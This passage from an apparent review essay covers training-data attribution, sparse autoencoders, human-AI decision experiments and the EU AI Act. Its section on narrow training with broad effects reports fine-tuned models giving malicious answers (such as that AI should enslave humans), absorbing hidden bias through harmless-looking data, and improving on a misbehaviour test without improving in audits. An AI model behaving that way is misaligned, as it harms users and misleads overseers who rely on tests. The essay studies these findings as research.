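Biderman and colleagues also complain that published work often confuses two kinds of estimate. Training again on the same data can produce a different network, so one kind of method estimates the average effect of changing the data over many reshuffled training runs. The other keeps the actual run fixed and estimates how each example affected that particular model. The results can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence than those seen early. A hospital that wants to explain one of the knee network's diagnoses should keep the run fixed, but it needs the average over many runs to judge whether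 its archive is safe to train on.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) greatly improved the estimates for a fixed training run. It calculates the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight by working backwards through every step of training. To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with everything else unchanged. For a small image network, the predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

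The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each output to be explained needs its own backward pass through the whole of training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this by measuring well-chosen combinations of outputs and estimating the rest, though they tested it only on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters. An estimate based on tiny changes in weight might also be inaccurate for deleting every tagged film from the knee archive, which is a far more drastic change than removing a random 1% of the data.

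Methods that need less computation still make basic mistakes. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as the constant value that a made-up function returns, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact came from a single document, the well-known method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. A search engine that matched words did much better, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

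Part of the problem was the standard loss, whose slope contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct word. A word the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without that factor. But the model often learned the fact from those words. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its few most relevant words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The source of a fact is probably easier to find than the source of a rule, though, because a rule may not appear in any single document.

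Even with a correct list of influential documents, a developer can't tell from the list what to do with them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of changing the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, so an estimate of one change's effect doesn't justify a conclusion about another's.

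Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small language model that sometimes produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents that scored highest for influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but noticeably damaged the model's command of ordinary language. The scores had failed to separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this, Coalson and colleagues penalised only short toxic stretches, about 2% of the tokens, and toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The original ranking was a poor guide to which documents to remove, but it led the researchers to an explanation they could test. Matlin and colleagues caution that a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right.

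### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behaviour far outside the subject the examples cover, even when there are only a few thousand of them. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked a selection of open questions unrelated to code, the original model gave no malicious answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans.

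Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The training examples seem to have been ambiguous in the same way as the knee archive, because they fitted a narrow rule about writing bad code and a broad rule about being an assistant that harms people equally well.

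Researchers at OpenAI then looked inside such models with a *sparse autoencoder*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe how one works. At a chosen layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, *d*ᵢ, and approximates *x* as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

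where *b* is a constant and *f*ᵢ, which can't be negative, measures how active feature *i* is. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. People then try to name each feature by reading the text that activates it most.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. Some features corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception, and raising a feature's activity changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. But 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also had no rigorous way to check that the features captured the model's real computations.

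In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the features of OpenAI's models before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature that became more active had previously responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising its activity in a normal model produced malicious answers, and lowering it in a fine-tuned model reduced them. This is good evidence of how the change spread. The model had apparently already learned to represent villains from ordinary text, and fine-tuning made that representation more active everywhere, even in conversations unrelated to code. These results don't fully explain why training had this effect instead of teaching the model a narrow rule that would have fitted the examples just as well.

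Such features may also help developers spot unwanted changes before training. Barez and colleagues describe *persona vectors*, directions inside a model that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these directions, and a developer can measure how far each training example points along one before using it. Reading the examples may not be enough to predict these changes, since in experiments on *subliminal learning*, a model picked up another model's hidden bias from seemingly harmless data such as number sequences.

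Good behaviour can spread too, but the training that looks most relevant doesn't always spread it. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of improving older Claude models. One test put the model in invented situations where it was tempted to misbehave. Training on examples that closely resembled the test raised the model's score on it, but the model did no better in separate audits. Training the model to advise users on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. It reduced misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, even though the test put the model itself, not a user, in the difficult situation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

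This may be because examples resembling the test fit two rules, "behave well" and "behave well in scenes like this one", while advice on a wide range of dilemmas fits only the broader rule. That explanation is a guess from the models' behaviour, and the comparison lacks the kind of internal evidence that OpenAI's researchers had. In both cases, people learned how far the training had generalised by testing the models afterwards.

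### Predicting failure from the inside

A hospital would prefer to find out before the network makes a mistake. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, propose a measure based on Grad-CAM. For each channel in a late layer of an image network, they multiply its average activity by its effect on the score for a class. The resulting list of numbers, *p*(*x*), shows which channels support that class for the image *x*. They average these lists over the training images of the class to get *p̄*, and then calculate

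shift = 1 − cosine of the angle between p(x) and p̄

Suppose a network has two channels and the average training pattern is (0.8, 0.6). A new image with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with this average, so its shift is 0.04. An image that uses just the second channel, with the pattern (0, 1), has a shift of 0.4.

In tests on three collections of everyday photographs, an image's shift had a correlation of at least 0.78 with how far its loss exceeded the average training loss for its class. The shifts also grew as the researchers degraded the test images more severely. In another test, they trained a network on coloured digits, so that it could use colour as a shortcut, and then tested it on randomly coloured ones. The shifts formed several separate clusters.

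Some of this correlation is built in, because the numbers in the pattern add up to roughly the network's score for the correct class, and the loss depends heavily on that score. A more serious problem for a hospital is that Deng and colleagues calculate the pattern for the image's true class, which a radiologist doesn't know when a new film arrives.

She could use the network's predicted class instead, but this would fail on the knee example. A network that relies on the tag clears the new patient because her film, like all the healthy training films, has no tag. The network's internal pattern for her film would therefore match the average healthy pattern, and the shift would be close to zero. The measure detects when a network is working differently from usual, but here the network's usual calculation gives the wrong answer.

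Features from sparse autoencoders have a related weakness. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, review a case in which researchers studied a model's activity on chat conversations and found a feature for refusing harmful requests. The feature did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data, so a concept found in one setting may not apply in another. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise list poor performance under distribution shift as the main limitation of methods that study internal mechanisms.

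This doesn't always happen. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it, which nobody could have assumed in advance.

Lee and colleagues use an invented translation model to show why the names people give to features are unreliable. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to every doctor also responds to every man, so either "doctor" neuron or "male" neuron would fit every training sentence. If the neuron detects doctors, the model may be choosing a masculine word because of the person's job, which would be a bias. If it detects men, the choice is not biased. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can show which one it detects. A feature that responded to every diseased film in the knee archive would be ambiguous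 in the same way.

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to test predictions made before training, because it is too easy to find an explanation that fits a finished model. They suggest three increasingly difficult goals: forecasting a property of a model from its training plan, intervening during training when something is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the property. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well it would behave afterwards, but they know of no published system that monitors and corrects training from start to finish at scale.

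So far, developers are best at predicting a model's overall loss, which they can estimate fairly accurately from its size and the computing power used to train it. That forecast would not help with the knee network, because rule "*s*" and rule "*t*" have the same loss on the archive. The hospital would need a forecast of how much weight the network will put on the tag.

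## Experiments with human reviewers

Even if a hospital could predict how the knee network will handle untagged films, a radiologist would still have to accept or reject its answer for each patient. Researchers study this step by asking people to make decisions with and without AI advice and counting their errors.

### What the experiments compare

A complete experiment measures the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, people who see the AI's answer, and people who also see an explanation. A person and an AI show *synergy* if they are more accurate together than either is alone. This standard is demanding because a person with AI advice can easily do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. *Overreliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

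Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of final decisions that are correct when the AI is right, and *w* the share that are correct when the AI is wrong. Then

accuracy together = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Someone who always follows the AI has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, and so matches its accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and people who see only its answer are right in 96% of the cases it gets right (*r* = 0.96) and 50% of the cases it gets wrong (*w* = 0.50). Their overall accuracy is then 88.6%. If an explanation makes the AI more persuasive, *r* might rise to 0.98 and *w* fall to 0.40. Overall accuracy would barely change, at 88.7%, but people would accept more of the AI's mistakes. This change would not show up in an experiment that reports only overall accuracy.

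Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies showing a benefit from explanations had used AI systems much more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made those participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them judge the AI's answers.

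So they chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants earned a few cents for each review they judged correctly and a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by always following the AI. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted phrases chosen by either LIME or a person.

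Every group that received AI advice achieved synergy, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the phrases behind the answer. Explanations generally helped when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong, much as in the made-up example above. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than LIME's, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

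The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A hospital most needs explanations to work when its model has learned a bad rule. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether they do with 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

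Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps therefore highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

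Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may therefore have slightly worsened performance or undone more than half of the harm caused by the model. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better without the model.

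This result is discouraging for the idea that a faithful explanation can at least warn a reviewer. The maps for the age model highlighted the wrong part of the body, and the clinicians knew where pneumonia occurs. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. Perhaps some clinicians saw a bright spine as imprecision in the map rather than evidence that the model was ignoring the lungs. Most explanations in the dog-breed study also failed to make people reject a network that relied on a planted shortcut.

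Smaller medical studies are harder to interpret. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant. The neurosurgeons completed the three conditions in sequence, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

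*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice. The experiment therefore measured *r* in the formula but not *w*, and an explanation that persuaded everyone to accept any advice, right or wrong, would have received a perfect score.

### Averages over many experiments

An experiment's results depend heavily on its task, so researchers have also pooled results from many experiments. They put the results on a common scale with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

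Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did clearly better than people alone, but somewhat worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received only the advice, to isolate the effect of the explanations. That analysis covered 7,706 participants, and the full review drew on 27 articles about classification tasks.

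| Meta-analysis | Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The same, where people outperformed the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The same, where the AI outperformed people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
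| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Explained advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point. Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly documented randomisation or participants excluded after the fact. The effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the remaining effect may come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

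Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected synergy. Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more. In one experiment they describe, an AI was 73% accurate at both detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate without the AI and 69% with it, so accepting all its answers would have been better. On the birds, they were 81% accurate without the AI and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

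This is only limited reassurance for a hospital whose network does badly on new patients. Its radiologists would then outperform the network, but the clinicians who saw the biased model did worse than they had alone. One possible reason is that they saw only three good and three bad predictions, all in the same session, and had little opportunity to learn which to distrust. The experiments behind the averages also differed very widely in their results, and Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain most of the differences.

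### Learning from outcomes

In most of these experiments, people never found out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked how much opportunity participants had to learn in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (telling people the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers had any conditions with outcome feedback.

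When people saw explanations without feedback, synergy was negative (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11, 148 effect sizes). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, at 0.30, but it comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

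It is reasonable to expect such a pattern, because an explanation gives people something to connect with the AI's mistakes. A radiologist who learned that the network had been wrong about three patients, and saw that its map had highlighted a corner of the film each time, could start to distrust such maps. If she never learned the outcomes, she could judge the maps only by how plausible they looked to her.

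However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but 24 effect sizes are few for such adjustments. The claim in the preprint's abstract that explanations increase synergy "only when humans can learn" is too strong. The abstract of the journal version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, describes an association and calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

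In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants who judged reviews learned after each one whether they had been right. Every group with AI advice achieved synergy, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did just as well as those who saw explanations, so feedback did not make the explanations useful in this case.

### Answers that a person can check

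*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. It argues that explanations usually fail because most describe how the model reached its answer instead.

Their main example is a maze. An AI states whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person has to either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, so even an unreliable AI can help. Suppose the AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let a person recognise a correct answer. Someone who solves 80% of the problems alone would then solve 82% of them (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) by accepting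 the AI's correct answers and working out the rest.

The same explanation may be enough for one question but not for another. If the task is to say which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit isn't enough, because the other two might be closer. The AI would have to draw the shortest path to each. Even in the original task, a valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

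On this view, an explanation can be useful for a single decision even if it isn't faithful. If an AI found the path by some strange method and drew it afterwards, the person could still check the drawing. But even a faithful list of everything that influenced a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend can't show that the prediction is true.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed people to check the answer. In five they did, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, showed synergy, but people also achieved it without explanations.

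The pattern is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were public, and some of the classifications are debatable. For the law-school questions, participants saw short arguments for an answer, which a careful reader could arguably check. The tasks also differ in other ways. Many in the larger group involved predicting events such as reoffending, which participants could not have verified in advance with any explanation. A better test would keep the task the same and change only whether the explanation can be checked.

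Three experiments from 2026 provide newer evidence, although none is quite that test. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for a Los Angeles court that handles debt cases in which the defendant never responds (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Before the court rules for the creditor, someone must check the file against a list of legal requirements. The assistant states whether each requirement is met and cites passages from the file. For example, it might quote the sentence that gives the date of the last payment and link to its page.

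After training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, either with the assistant or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some that unassisted students would probably have avoided. Assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this difference was not statistically significant. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact.

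These results fit Fok and Weld's proposal well, but they don't isolate the effect of the citations because no group received the assistant's recommendations without citations. A quotation can also show only that a required statement is in the file, not that it is missing.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. For one type of question, the human players on a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. People and AI did better together than either did alone. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The agents wrote their own explanations, however, so better agents may simply have cited more clues.

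Unlike the participants in many other experiments, the players were more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. They ignored good advice especially often when one of the two agents agreed with their initial wrong answer. Experts who commit to an answer first may need help changing their minds rather than protection from persuasion.

Results were less encouraging for people without special expertise. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online participants difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had reported low confidence. Participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

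The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from the 38% of questions that the model had answered correctly. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by narrowing a long text to a specific claim. As in the court study, no group saw the suggestions without the explanations, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

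Fok and Weld's proposal also helps explain the result with the biased pneumonia model. A heat map over the spine gives a clinician a reason to ignore the model but doesn't help them diagnose the patient. If every clinician had understood the maps perfectly and ignored the biased model, they would only have returned to their unaided accuracy of about 73%. Synergy would have required evidence about the patient. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but that contextual information an AI might lack did.

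In the knee example, a network that diagnosed arthritis could outline the damaged part of the joint, and a radiologist could check the diagnosis by looking there. But the network wrongly cleared a patient who has arthritis. No highlighted region can prove that a film contains no sign of disease, so the radiologist would have to read the whole film as if she had no network. Explanations that people can check may therefore protect patients better from false alarms than from missed diagnoses.

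### Reviewers facing unfamiliar cases

Little of this evidence concerns distribution shift. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments by features such as task type and AI type, and Haag by explanation type and risk of bias, but neither separated cases that resembled the AI's training data from cases that didn't. Bansal and colleagues took their test reviews from the same collections as the training reviews. The trivia tournament used questions written to be hard for both people and AI, with no ordinary questions for comparison. Xu and colleagues call the reliability of human oversight under "distributional change" an open problem.

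The pneumonia study comes closest. A model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia fails on an 80-year-old with healthy lungs, much as the tag rule fails on an untagged film. But Jabbour and colleagues changed the model, not the patients, so the clinicians did not work with a reliable model before seeing it fail on other patients.

That order of events could matter a lot. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. They argue that the AI turning out to be wrong is not enough to make reliance inappropriate. By that standard, a radiologist who follows a network with an excellent record is behaving sensibly, and she may still be doing so when she follows it for the first patient to whom that record does not apply.

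Outcome feedback could make this worse. At the first hospital, the tag rule is always right, so every outcome would increase the radiologist's trust in it. If she then moved with the network to the hospital that tags nothing, she would trust it more than a colleague who had never used it would. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers a series of cases where a shortcut works, then switching without warning to cases where it fails, and varying both the explanations and the feedback.

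Feedback from the new hospital would be much more useful if it arrived quickly. There, 30% of patients have arthritis and the network clears everyone, so the chance that the first ten patients include at least one missed case is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. For a disease that affects one patient in a hundred, the radiologist would need to learn the true diagnoses of about 355 patients to have the same chance of finding at least one missed case.

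## What reviewers ask for and what the law requires

In most of those experiments, researchers decided what the reviewers would see. Other researchers have asked people what they want to know before relying on a model. European law also requires some of this information, although many of the duties do not apply yet.

### Getting to know a model

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a deep network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "point of view", since grading a tumour is partly subjective. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades borderline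 tumours severely can allow for it.

Developers may not know what users need to be told. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* describes how writing introductory materials for a prostate cancer AI assistant changed a Google team's understanding of users' requirements.

In *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about a system for assessing stroke rehabilitation. Besides the usual accuracy figures, participants wanted benchmarks to compare them with, an account of the system's practical benefits, and a chance to try it. The knee hospital could learn a lot from a trial, provided its radiologists used their own untagged films.

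### An alarm the doctor did not expect

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, heard more requests about individual patients. They interviewed ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The clinicians discussed hypothetical tools. Those from intensive care imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and those from the emergency department imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

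The clinicians wanted to see which variables had driven the prediction, both for this patient and for patients in general, so that they could compare the prediction with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what information the model had not used, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if the reasons for its inaccuracy were clear. They asked for a certainty score, and suggested that the system could report only very certain predictions, because they already had too many alarms. They were less interested in seeing similar past patients. Such comparisons might help with a difficult diagnosis, but there is little time for them in an emergency, and patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.

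A certainty score would not help the knee patient much. Rule "*t*" treats her like any healthy patient at the first hospital, so a score based on its output would be just as high for her, and a certainty threshold would not block the wrong answer. A note that the training archive contained no untagged film of a diseased knee would be much more useful.

To keep using a tool, the clinicians also needed it to be right repeatedly about their own patients. This test is sensible, but the tag rule would pass it at the first hospital.

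They also saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. That is a different purpose from catching the model's mistakes, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation might serve it quite well.

### Birdwatchers, and the limits of asking

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) studied 20 users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users saw mock-ups of explanations the app might give. They were more interested in practical information than in technical details. They hoped explanations would help them judge when to trust the app, get better at identifying birds, take photographs the app could use more easily, and give its developers useful feedback. They preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, as people do when they explain an identification.

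A preference like this is weak evidence about which explanations work, because people looking at a mock-up can judge whether they like that kind of explanation but not whether it would be faithful to a real model. The prototype networks that Hoffmann and colleagues tested also explained their answers by matching parts of birds, but they relied partly on invisible traces of image compression.

Interviews can show what people feel is missing, but not whether having it would improve their decisions. The Toronto clinicians asked which variables drove a prediction, but in the experiments Haag pooled, feature attributions added little beyond the AI's answer. People are also unlikely to ask about problems they have never encountered. A radiologist who has never heard of a network relying on a hospital tag has no reason to ask how the archive labelled its films.

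The samples were small, too. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose ten clinicians who already knew about machine-learning tools. They report that the interviews had stopped producing new themes, so the interviews probably covered this group's main concerns. But ten people are too few to show how common each concern is among clinicians generally.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

In both Toronto scenarios, the clinician disagreed with the model. Ilievski and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model predicts tumour type 1 and the doctor diagnoses type 3. Comparing the two outputs shows only that at least one is wrong. Resolving the disagreement requires comparing how the doctor and the model reached their answers, in terms of concepts and the relations between them.

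Suppose, as an invented example, that type 1 tumours have smooth edges and type 3 tumours have irregular edges and dead tissue at the centre. If the model detects a smooth edge where the doctor sees an irregular one, they differ on a concept, and the doctor can look again or order another scan. If both detect dead tissue but only the doctor takes its position into account, they differ on a relation. In either case, a heat map might highlight the whole tumour, which would not help the doctor find where they differ.

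The doctor might also agree with the model on all of this and still reach a different diagnosis. They may weigh the same evidence differently, or the model may be using something its explanation leaves out, such as the type of scanner.

According to Ilievski and colleagues, a basic difficulty is that people reason about causes, while deep networks learn associations. They suggest that explanations based on concepts and relations could provide a common language. The audit in which dermatologists described altered photographs of moles is one way to find suitable concepts. Ilievski and colleagues also want models to learn from people's corrections and retain them. One approach they mention is a language game, in which people and models reach a shared understanding through repeated interaction.

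So far this is a proposal, and they acknowledge that there is little research on how well human-AI teams generalise. Elton's objection to the lung-nodule networks also applies here, because the doctor might spend time discussing features that had not affected the model's answer. Learning from the doctor's corrections is also risky, because the doctor may be wrong.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. The knee network would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

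The European Commission publishes the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it.

Other parts of Article 13 are less strict. Developers have to describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and give relevant information about the training and test data, only "when appropriate". They have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output "where applicable". This seems to mean that developers don't have to add this ability to a system that lacks it.

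The developer of the knee network doesn't know that it relies on the tag, so the instructions probably wouldn't mention it. However, researchers have been reporting such shortcuts for years, so a regulator could argue that the problem was foreseeable.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system. Developers must supply it in a way that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

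- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

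Article 14 of the AI Act does not require evidence that overseers catch a system's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A radiologist may know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer because she has two minutes for each film.

Article 86 gives the people affected by a decision, not the reviewer, a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

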